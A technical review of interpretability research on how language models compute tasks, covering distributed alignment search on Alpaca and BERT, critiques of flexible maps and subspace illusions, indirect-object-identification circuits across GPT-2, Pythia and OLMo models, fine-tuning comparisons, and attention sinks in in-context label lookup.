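The obvious algorithm stores x₁ and x₂ as separate variables and then combines them. The network's two neurons hold exactly these two inputs, but rotated by 20 degrees. If an experimenter runs the algorithm on (0, 1) but takes the first variable from (1, 1), both variables are true and so is the output. Making the same swap in the first neuron raises h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60, but the sum is then only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" and the algorithm seems not to fit. If the experimenter instead rotates the activations back, swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true".

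In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one:

1. The researcher chooses a variable of the algorithm, a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k.
2. A rotation R turns the activation vector at that position into new coordinates, the first k of which stand for the variable.
3. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, replaces the base's first k coordinates with the source's, rotates back and lets the later layers finish.
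4. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's output closer to what the algorithm gives after the same swap, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many such pairs, the researcher measures the interchange intervention accuracy (how often the two outputs match) on new pairs.

If the columns of U are the k directions that R assigns to the variable, step 3 changes the base activation h_b to

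h_b + UUᵀ(h_s − h_b),

where h_s is the source activation. The swap is therefore activation patching along k directions only.

Geiger and colleagues first tried the method on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. An algorithm that checks each pair separately matched the network 100 percent of the time in the first layer. Without a rotation, the best match was 73 percent.

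Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. A variable for whether one word implies the other (as "taxi" implies "car") again reached 100 percent accuracy. But when they learned a second rotation inside the chosen subspace, they found the identity of one of the two words there, with up to 98 percent accuracy. BERT had stored the two words side by side and compared them later. In the small network, the same check did no better than chance, so the small network had stored the result of a comparison. All these figures come from the pairs they used to fit the rotations.

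### The price-tagging test on Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt gives a price range, such as 2.50 to 7.50 dollars, followed by an amount, and asks the model to say yes if the amount is within the range and no otherwise. Alpaca answered 85 percent of these prompts correctly when the bounds were between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart. Wu and colleagues had tried mathematics, logic and coding tasks on several instruction-tuned models, but had mostly struggled to find tasks that the models did well.

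They proposed four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. Two compare the amount with the bounds. A third calculates the midpoint between the bounds and checks whether the amount is within half the bracket's width of that midpoint. The fourth passes both bounds as a unit to a final step, which does the remaining computation.

A single pair of prompts can separate the lower-bound hypothesis from the others. Suppose the base prompt has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, and the source prompt has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. The right answer to both is no. If the swapped activations hold the comparison with the lower bound, the base answer should change to yes, because the source amount is above its lower bound and the base amount is below its upper bound. If they hold the bracket, the model should compare 1.50 with 3.50 and 8.50 and still answer no.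 If they hold the midpoint, the answer should also be no, because the new midpoint of 6.00 is 4.50 away from the base amount. Swapping the finished answer would also give no.

Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. Their version of DAS also learns how many dimensions to use. The table gives the best match for each algorithm and the approximate match with a random rotation.

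| Algorithm | Variable to swap | Best match | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| Left and right boundary | that comparison, or the one with the upper bound | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint between the bounds | 70% | 60% |
| Bracket identity | both bounds as a unit | 72% | 60% |

The two boundary algorithms beat a random rotation by about 40 points, and the other two by only 10 to 12. Each figure is the best over many positions and three runs, which inflates all of them a little, but hardly enough to explain the gap between the two pairs. The boundary algorithms are compatible, because the first just doesn't explain the comparison with the upper bound. Around layer 10, the match was high at tokens shortly after the amount, fell at the next few, and rose again at the last token of the prompt. Wu and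 colleagues infer that Alpaca makes the comparisons early and later copies the results to the end of the prompt.

The 90 percent match is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy of 85 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state. Alternatively, the fitted rotation may have learned part of the task. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the left-and-right algorithm still matched 71 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the same mechanism on those prompts and narrowly misses the right answer, but this match could also reflect what the rotation has learned.

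The transfer tests are stronger evidence, because the rotation stayed fixed while the prompts changed:

- A rotation fitted only on prompts with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 matched 94 percent of the time. On prompts with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51, it matched 95 percent of the time. These brackets overlap by only two cents, so the rotation can't have relied on which amounts are acceptable.
- With an unrelated sentence such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights" at the start of the prompt, the match was 83 percent.
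- When the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no, the match was also 83 percent. The pattern across layers changed mainly in the top layers at the last token, where the model settles on a word.

Wu and colleagues also ran the search on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task. The match ranged from 0 to 69 percent depending on the token, while always giving the most common answer would score 66 percent. They even found directions that shifted the model's output to "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But the match fell to zero in every transfer test and on a second model with different random weights. The structure they found in Alpaca survived the same transfer tests.

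This is good evidence that an instruction-tuned model contains variables that behave like the two comparisons, but it comes from one task on one model. Wu and colleagues also don't report the second-rotation check that changed the interpretation of BERT. They searched one token position at a time, because a rotation covering ten positions would have needed 1.6 billion parameters, so the search could miss a variable spread over several tokens.

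Mueller and colleagues later applied the method to other models, using it to look for variables in MIB. HyperDAS (Sun and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the method by training a second neural network to find where the model stores a variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of DAS that allows any learned invertible map, not just rotations, and reserves part of the new coordinates for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

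### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

A more flexible map can find variables that a rotation misses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer.
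- For every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations produces that output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own, with at least one left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task passes every interchange test on the network, given a suitable map.

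The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Because the inputs form a list and each coordinate can be any real number, the map can assign every activation a different number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

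In the earlier three-number sum, suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (2, 5, 9). If the algorithm's variable is a + b, the map turns the mixed coordinates into an activation for which the network outputs 10. If the variable is b + c, the map turns them into an activation for which the network outputs 15. The map can do either even if the network calculates neither partial sum. A rotation doesn't allow this choice of activation, because the swap formula determines the patched activation once the k directions are chosen.

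Sutter and colleagues argue that their assumptions are realistic. For example, they prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, as long as it computes with exact real numbers. But the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones.

They therefore trained flexible maps using invertible neural networks. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations matched the expected algorithm much worse in the third layer than in the first. Flexible maps matched it almost perfectly in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. The most complex maps matched the algorithm over 80 percent of the time even on networks with random weights.

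They also used IOI sentences and four sizes of Pythia, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Only the two larger models learn to complete such sentences, but with a flexible map, the algorithm matched all four models almost perfectly before any training. With rotations, the match for the largest model became nearly perfect only after full training, rising roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

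The fit to the untrained model depended on reusing names. The original test sentences were new, but their names had also appeared in the sentences used for fitting. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer find a match in the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the flexible map still matched perfectly and the rotation matched reasonably well.

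But new test inputs don't always reveal that an algorithm is wrong. Sutter and colleagues show this with networks trained to use a known algorithm. The task is to evaluate "(A and B) or (B and C)", which is logically the same as "B and (A or C)". One algorithm stores the values of "A and B" and "B and C", while the other stores the values of "B" and "A or C". They trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. In the layer where they had placed these variables, rotations matched the true algorithm perfectly. They matched the wrong one about 75 percent of the time in the first network and 65 percent in the second. With flexible maps, the wrong algorithm matched almost as well as the true one, even on new inputs.

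The wrong algorithm's score of 65 to 75 percent also shows that a moderately good match means little, even with a rotation. Llama's 65 percent for the carry in MIB is in the same range. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but Llama's score is weak evidence that it carries unless other algorithms score clearly lower.

In practice, even flexible maps can't fit every algorithm. For the task with two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that only stores the first object and leaves all comparisons to the end. The match stayed near 50 percent with every type of map. A flexible map could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples, reaching over 99 percent accuracy on those same examples, but it could not fit 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that their map was too small to represent the complicated function that the theorem requires.

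Researchers need to limit the map but have no general principle for setting the limit. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the close link between the rotations' match and Pythia's accuracy favours rotations, but say they cannot justify this formally. They also cite evidence that some networks store information in ways no rotation can separate. Rotations can still separate some curved arrangements. If a model stores the days of the week on a circle, for example, a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, and researchers can then swap both of the plane's dimensions together.

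### Several explanations for one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that several algorithms could fit one small logical network, several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and one algorithm could fit different subspaces of the same network.

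This ambiguity is harmless for the two boundary algorithms, which both fit Alpaca because one is a less detailed version of the other. It is more serious for the two formulas for A, B and C, because they predict different results when someone changes an intermediate value. If both fit, an experimenter can't tell from the match alone which variable to edit. Ambiguity about the subspace also leaves open which directions to remove in an ablation. Nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a model the size of Alpaca, so we don't know how many algorithms would fit it as well as the boundary comparisons do.

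### Swaps that act through an unused direction

Even a direction found by rotation can control the output without playing any part in the model's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. It arises when the chosen subspace combines information that doesn't affect the output with a pathway that is normally inactive.

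A made-up activation with two coordinates shows how this works. The first coordinate is 1 or −1 depending on some feature of the input, but no later component uses it. Changing the second would strongly affect the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. Swapping either coordinate alone between two ordinary inputs has no effect, because the first is unused and the second is 0 on both inputs.

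If the experimenter now swaps along the diagonal between the two coordinates, with source activation (1, 0) and base activation (−1, 0), the swap formula gives (0, 1). The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes as if the model had used the feature. Gradient descent would favour this diagonal, as it would any direction that produces the predicted output. Swapping the whole activation would expose the problem, because the result, (1, 0), leaves the output unchanged.

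Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The network with two neurons shows why an ignored part doesn't make a direction wrong. Its output depends only on h₁ + h₂, so part of the correct direction for x₁ has no effect by itself, but the explanation works only if that part is included. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping x₁ along the full direction gives (1, 1), and the network correctly outputs "true". Swapping only the part that affects the output makes the sum 1.28, the same as for the source, and the network outputs "false".

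The part that affects the output should also vary with the feature on ordinary inputs. The sum h₁ + h₂ varies with x₁, but the second coordinate in the made-up activation never changes. Makelov and colleagues ask for additional evidence that the chosen subspace is the one the model uses, but they don't reject subspace patching.

The transfer tests on Alpaca only partly address this concern. A dormant pathway could work equally well with new bounds if the ignored coordinate still recorded the comparison. The transfer from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False" is harder to explain this way, because a direction that only pushed the model towards the word "yes" would have failed.

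### Checks on a fitted map

Researchers should fix the type of map and the number of dimensions before seeing any results, since testing on new inputs can't make up for a map that is too flexible. Fewer dimensions also leave less room for unrelated information. In Alpaca, each variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400, although a single direction can record whether a comparison is true. Reporting the match for several numbers of dimensions would show how much of it depends on the extra ones. In the network that compares two pairs, one dimension per variable gave an 88 percent match. Schiffman's algorithmic cores avoid part of the problem, because he finds them without reference to an algorithm.

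The test inputs should differ from the fitting inputs in whatever the map could memorise. This meant using new names for Pythia and new bounds for Alpaca. A test that only recombined names from the fitting inputs would not have detected the perfect match in the untrained model.

Rival algorithms have to solve the task as well as the favoured one but predict different outputs after a swap. Without the midpoint and bracket algorithms for comparison, nobody could tell whether 86 percent is high for Alpaca. The comparison covers only the rivals someone has listed, so it can't rule out an algorithm nobody has thought of.

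Repeating the search on a model with random weights measures how much the map can achieve by itself. The random model should be the same size as the trained one, because larger networks offer more random structure to exploit. Geiger and colleagues found that even rotations could control an untrained network once its hidden layer was far larger than the input. A better result on the trained model is still limited evidence, because a trained model has many features that a random one lacks, and the search could combine them into a variable that the model never uses.

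A researcher could test for the two-branch conditional using the task with people and their cities, with the direction of lookup as the variable. They could fit a rotation with a small, fixed k to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on one set of names and cities, then test it on another. In the rival algorithms, the variable to swap would be the item to look up or the finished answer. If the direction of lookup fits clearly better than both, and the same search fails on a Qwen model with random weights, that would be much better evidence of a switch than the collapse ratios on IOI sentences.

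## Whether one task gets one circuit across size, training and instruction tuning

Even a well-tested finding about Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct would apply only to that model. How far it extends to larger models, other model families or the same model before instruction tuning depends on how much the mechanism for a task varies between models. IOI is a good task for studying this variation because researchers have traced its circuit in GPT-2 small, trained tiny networks only on IOI, and searched for similar attention heads in several other models.

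### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked backwards from that output with a method they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching lets all later components react to a head's changed output, so it mixes the head's direct effect with its effects through other heads. Path patching sends the changed output to one chosen target, such as the final logits or a later head's query, and holds the other heads at their original outputs. They found 26 heads of seven kinds.

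| Kind of head | Number | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", copies information about the "John" just before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attends to the first one and writes its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attends to "went" and also writes the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At "to", attends to the second "John" and steers the name movers away from the first |
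| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | In most cases, copies "Mary" if the name movers are disabled |

The S-inhibition heads could identify "John" to the name movers by name or by location. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the name, its position or both had changed. The resulting margin was roughly

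2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Swapping only the name left a margin of 1.77, so the model still preferred "Mary", while swapping only the position reduced the margin to −0.99. The circuit therefore mostly avoids a place in the sentence, whereas the three-step procedure on paper drops a name. This fits Schiffman's finding that changing only the repeated name's identity did not reliably reverse a model's answer.

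If the circuit depends on detecting repetition, a second mention of "Mary" should also cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the mention of John's gift, the model preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on ordinary IOI sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent.

The 26 heads preserve 87 percent of the margin, but they aren't the whole mechanism. Wang and colleagues searched for subsets whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found one that produced a gap of 3.09 logits, compared with a full margin of 3.56. They also left the MLPs intact throughout. Disabling every MLP after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task.

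### Two heads trained only on IOI

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained far smaller networks on the bare structure of the task. Each input consists of a start marker, two names, one of those names again and an end marker. For "John Mary John", the correct answer is "Mary". The network has one layer, no MLPs, no normalisation and an eight-dimensional residual stream. With one head, it gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads and the same number of parameters, it answered every input correctly. But the six names allow only 60 inputs, and every training batch contained all of them, so perfect accuracy doesn't show how the network would handle a new sequence.

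Adhikari compared each head's output with the vectors for the correct name, c, and the wrong name, w. One head's output pointed mostly along their sum and the other's mostly along their difference. Together, the additive and contrastive heads write

a(c + w) + b(c − w) = (a + b)c + (a − b)w,

so the wrong name cancels when a and b are about equal. The division isn't clean, because the contrastive head's output also points partly along the sum.

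According to Adhikari, the contrastive head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. No head in a one-layer network can select the unrepeated name. The query at the end marker is identical for every input, and each name's key depends only on the name and its position, so the ratio of attention between the first two names is the same whichever of them comes third. Adhikari's attention maps are averages, and averaging can make a head appear to select the unrepeated name. If the head favours some names over others, its attention to a favoured name is split between two positions when the name occurs twice, but falls on a single position when it occurs once.

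The network doesn't need to detect repetition, because the third name is always the repeated one. It could add the first two names and subtract the third. For "John Mary John", this would leave 1 for "Mary" and 0 for every other name. Some of Adhikari's results fit this solution. When he gave all names the same vector, the additive head still attended to the first two names, and the contrastive head attended mainly to the third. A network trained without position information reached only about 70 percent accuracy. The solution would also explain why a network with one head fails. A single head that copies names can't favour the one that occurs only once, and a single head that subtracts them pushes both names in the prompt below the four absent ones.

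Adhikari also trained a network with two layers and one head in each. The first layer can move information about the earlier names to the third name's position, and the second can move it from there to the end marker. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100 percent, while removing it from the values reduced accuracy by 93 percent and from the keys by 27 percent. The values mattered much more than the keys in this test, although Adhikari's abstract attributes the connection primarily to queries and keys.

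### What the small networks lack

The additive head partly resembles GPT-2's name movers, but it copies both names instead of one. The contrastive head and GPT-2's S-inhibition heads both use the later mention to suppress the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads do this by redirecting other heads' attention, while the contrastive head acts on the logits directly. The two-layer network is closer to GPT-2 in this respect, because its earlier head changes what the later one attends to.

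The small networks have no counterpart to the negative or backup name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that negative heads help the model hedge, since training on text heavily penalises confident mistakes. Hedging would not help on the symbolic task, which always has a certain answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. If so, the backups result from GPT-2's training method rather than its training data. The previous-token and induction heads help the model continue any repeated passage of text, and the IOI circuit apparently reuses them.

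Adhikari suggests that large models have more complicated circuits because they must perform many tasks. Comparing GPT-2 with the small network can't establish this, because GPT-2 also has more layers and the repeated name appears in different places in its input. If the small network developed duplicate-token heads when trained on sequences of varying length, that would show that varied positions are enough to produce them, without any text.

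### One family across training and size

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed IOI and three other tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model never learned IOI. In the others, name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, as performance rose or just before.

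Different heads then came to fill these roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept performing the task.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured three links: from the name-copying and copy-suppression heads to the output, from the S-inhibition heads to those heads, and from the duplicate-token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads. For each link, they divided the effect of ablating the heads at its start by the effect of ablating every head that could influence the same target. The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the link to the output. They didn't change dramatically when heads exchanged roles, and they were also high in the larger models.

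This is good evidence, at least within Pythia, that roles persist when the heads that fill them change. It is weaker evidence that the whole algorithm persists, because Tigges and colleagues selected heads at each checkpoint by testing for the expected roles, which guaranteed that the heads they studied would fit the description. Those heads also account for just over 50 percent of the effect, leaving nearly half to other heads.

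Some roles differ even within this family. The larger models have duplicate-token heads in their IOI circuits, but the 160-million-parameter model does not. Copy-suppression heads attend to earlier words and lower the logits of words the model already predicts strongly. In GPT-2 small they lower the correct name's logit, but in Pythia they lower the repeated name's logit, which helps with the task. Adhikari's contrastive head may therefore have a closer counterpart in Pythia than in GPT-2.

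### Divergence between families

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, two models from another developer. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 MLPs in a layer. Xu selected heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured how often the correct name remained the top prediction.

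| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90% | 88% | 59% |
| Previous-token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |

For the last two rows, Xu also ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The average changes ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 11. Xu concludes that each model implements IOI differently, because a different group of heads matters most in each.

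The models look more alike on other measurements in the paper. Ablating the S-inhibition group in OLMoE hardly affected accuracy but reduced the margin from 3.95 to 0.95 logits. In Pythia, ablating the name-mover and S-inhibition groups together cut accuracy by 53 points and reversed the model's preference between the two names. So heads that attend to the repeated name matter in all three models, but to different degrees.

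Selecting heads by attention also mixes heads with opposite effects. GPT-2's negative name movers attend to the same name as the ordinary ones, so Xu's selection would include both. If Pythia's name-mover group contained both kinds, that could explain why removing it raised accuracy. It might also reconcile this result with that of Tigges and colleagues, who counted a head only if ablating it reduced the margin.

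Pythia's dependence on previous-token heads is the strongest sign of a real difference between the models. Ablating these heads left performance unchanged on a task that requires a later year, so the dependence doesn't reflect general damage. But Xu studied one trained copy of each model, so the difference might also appear between two training runs of the same model. Xu also reports a baseline in which GPT-2 small prefers the correct name only 57 percent of the time, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3 percent on similar sentences, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

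Across four tasks and three models, Xu found no two cases in which the same group mattered most with the same effect size. This is weak evidence of divergence, because effect sizes rarely coincide. When the models had to recall which of two people lived in which city, both OLMo and OLMoE depended most on previous-token heads. Ablating these heads lowered their scores by 32 and 38 points, respectively.

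In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". They patched activations between pairs of questions that had the same two numbers in opposite order. In the four Qwen models, one or two attention heads seemed to produce the answer. They then plotted the residual stream along its two directions of greatest variation. In the Qwen models, questions with the answers "yes" and "no" overlapped before those heads' layer and separated after it. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they separated before the strongest head, several layers earlier in one model and shortly before it in the other. Bhardia and colleagues infer that these two models spread the computation over many components.

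Their patching results support this for Gemma but not for Llama. The table gives the recovery from patching the two strongest heads separately.

| Model | Strongest head | Next strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 |

By this measure, a single head stands out more in Llama than in the larger Qwen model. The plots are weak evidence that Qwen lacks the answer in earlier layers, because the answer could lie along a direction with less variation. Bhardia and colleagues list only the Llama and Gemma models as instruction-tuned, so tuning could explain some of the difference they attribute to model family.

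### Patching between a base model and its tuned versions

Comparing versions of one model avoids that confusion. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) did so in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, using a task whose prompt places objects in seven lettered boxes and then asks what one box contains. In LLaMA-7B, they found a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. The first three groups pass along the position of the relevant item, much as GPT-2 passes along the position of the repeated name. The last group attends to the object at that position and retrieves it.

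They then tested the same 72 heads in three tuned versions of the model, replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

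Random circuits with the same number of heads at each position scored at most 1 percent. The original circuit survived, but it accounts for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained and 6 of the 16 that FLoat gained. New searches in these two models found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all the original heads, so arithmetic training had added components as well as strengthening old ones. Vicuna, the version closest to ordinary instruction tuning, barely improved, so it offers little evidence about how tuning improves a circuit.

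To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary patching uses activations from the same model on a different input. This method runs the base and tuned models on the same input, replaces the outputs of selected heads in the base model with those of the same heads in the tuned model, and recomputes the base model's later layers. The base model's performance improved, which probably wouldn't have happened if tuning had changed how the heads encode information. Prakash and colleagues trace the gain to better position information and a better representation of the object it points to. The outputs can be swapped directly because both models started from the same weights. Swapping them between Pythia and Qwen would require a map from one model's activations to the other's.

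Pandere and colleagues studied a case where instruction tuning changed behaviour much more. They gave base and tuned versions of three models false statements such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The base models followed the false statement 65 to 87 percent of the time, and the tuned models 22 to 37 percent. Yet the two versions of each model shared eight or nine of their ten most important heads. Ablating the five heads that most favoured the prompt made every version follow the false statement less, while ablating random late heads had almost no effect.

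This shows that tuning kept the heads, but not how it changed the behaviour. Pandere and colleagues describe the heads as reweighted towards stored knowledge, but the average moved by at most 0.046 on their scale, which runs from −1 for a pure memory head to 1 for a pure context head. The connections changed more than the heads. In Qwen, the two versions shared 28 of their 50 most important connections. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia that repeated searches of a single model can also disagree, so the partial overlap doesn't necessarily mean that tuning rewired the model.

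Estimates of how much tuning strengthens a head also depend on which heads one compares. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports a doubling, but only for the ten early heads that were strongest in the tuned model, and choosing heads that way exaggerates the growth. A line fitted to the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests an increase of about a third.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines heads that represent the task a prompt calls for, in base and tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The heads largely overlap between the two versions, but the base models have fewer for most tasks. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares whole layers of Gemma-2-9B before and after tuning. The activations are similar on web text, but differ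 in later layers on prompts that contain instructions. Comparing models only on plain sentences, which IOI experiments usually use, could therefore miss changes from tuning. None of these base-and-tuned comparisons includes IOI, so they don't show whether the layer-25 head that Khemais found in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had the same role before tuning.

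## Label lookup built by hand, trained from scratch and found in pretrained models

For IOI, different researchers studied tiny networks and pretrained models, and they used different measurements. Gao and Gao instead studied a single task, labelling a sentence using examples in the prompt, in hand-built networks, small networks trained from scratch, pretrained models and instruction-tuned models.

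### One prompt, step by step

The labels are arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", so the model can learn what they stand for only from the prompt. In the prompt below, sentences about food are labeled "foo" and sentences of praise "bar". An arrow separates each sentence from its label, and the model has to predict the label after the last arrow.

| Sentence | Label | Information available at the label |
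|---|---|---|
| The omelet was folded over melted cheese | foo | food, "foo" |
| a wonderful, heartfelt film | bar | praise, "bar" |
| an absolute joy to read | bar | praise, "bar", repeated |
| The pancakes were stacked with syrup | foo | food, "foo", repeated |
| The steak rested before it was sliced | ? | – |

In Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 36 layers of 32 heads, the circuit works as follows:

1. In layers 1 to 9, sixteen duplicate-token heads attend from the second "bar" and the second "foo" to the earlier copies, which marks these labels as repeats.
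2. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty writer heads attend from each label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the residual stream at the label. The label's position now holds both a class and a label, and Gao and Gao call it a slot.
3. In layers 20 to 23, pooling heads collect the repeat marks at the last arrow. There they form a single direction, the gate.
4. In layers 22 and 23, two heads write the class of the steak sentence at the last arrow.
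5. In layers 21 to 29, reader heads compare this class with the classes in the slots, attend to the two food slots and copy "foo". There are about ninety readers in the upper layers.
6. In the last six layers, copier heads turn what the readers collected into logits.

Twenty-four brake heads in layers 22 to 34 lower the logit of the most recent label, which in this prompt is the right answer, "foo". They are still useful because the readers favour recent slots, and without the brakes the model tends to choose whichever label came last.

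In a matched version of the prompt, the last two labels are "vex" and "baz", so no label repeats. The readers then put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, which has nothing relevant to copy. A position that attracts attention regardless of its content is called an attention sink. Head 11 in layer 29 puts 91 percent of its attention on the first token when all four labels differ and 21 percent when labels repeat.

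### How the gate opens the lookup

The sink competes with the slots for each reader's attention. Suppose that n of the N slots match the query's class, that each matching slot has the attention score L, and that each of the others has the score 0. The share of attention on the matching slots is then

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S),

where S is the sink's score and r is the combined weight of all other positions. With invented values of n = 2, N = 4, L = 2, r = 0 and S = 4, the matching slots get 21 percent of the attention and the sink gets 76 percent. Lowering S from 4 to 1 raises the slots' share to 76 percent and cuts the sink's to 14 percent, although the match between query and slots is no better than before.

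The gate mainly lowers the sink's score relative to the matching slots. When Gao and Gao added the gate direction to prompts without repeats, at the strength Qwen itself uses, the sink's relative score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 in the three strongest readers. Random directions of the same length changed it by at most 0.2. The gate direction also widened the gap between matching and other slots, but by less than 0.5.

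They then fitted L, S and r for each head on prompts with twelve examples, although S and r can't be separated because only their combined weight matters. The formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. An error below 0.1 is easy to achieve for some of these heads, which put as little as 3 percent of their attention on the slots. As a harder test, they applied the same constants to new prompts. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama with one slot per class, but 0.15 and 0.13 with eighteen examples, above the limit of 0.07 they had set for those prompts. Extra slots divided a roughly fixed amount of attention. For example, head 11 in layer 29 gave 18 percent to six matching slots and 19 percent to nine.

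### Why softmax attention needs a sink

Softmax weights add up to one, so a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem about a network that must write the average of the earlier tokens' vectors at a trigger token and nothing at any other position. To write nothing, a head has to attend to tokens whose values are close to zero. Ordinary tokens can't have such values because the head needs their content at the trigger, so it has to attend to the start token, which has no content. With ReLU attention, where the weights need not add up to one, a network can solve the same task without this attention sink.

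The theorem requires a single-layer model to have a sink at nearly every position without a trigger, but for several layers it guarantees only that some layer has one at some position. The theorem covers averaging, which is simpler than looking up a class, though Ran-Milo expects nearly the same proof to cover retrieval. If it does, finding a sink in both a small network and a large one is weak evidence that they share anything beyond softmax attention.

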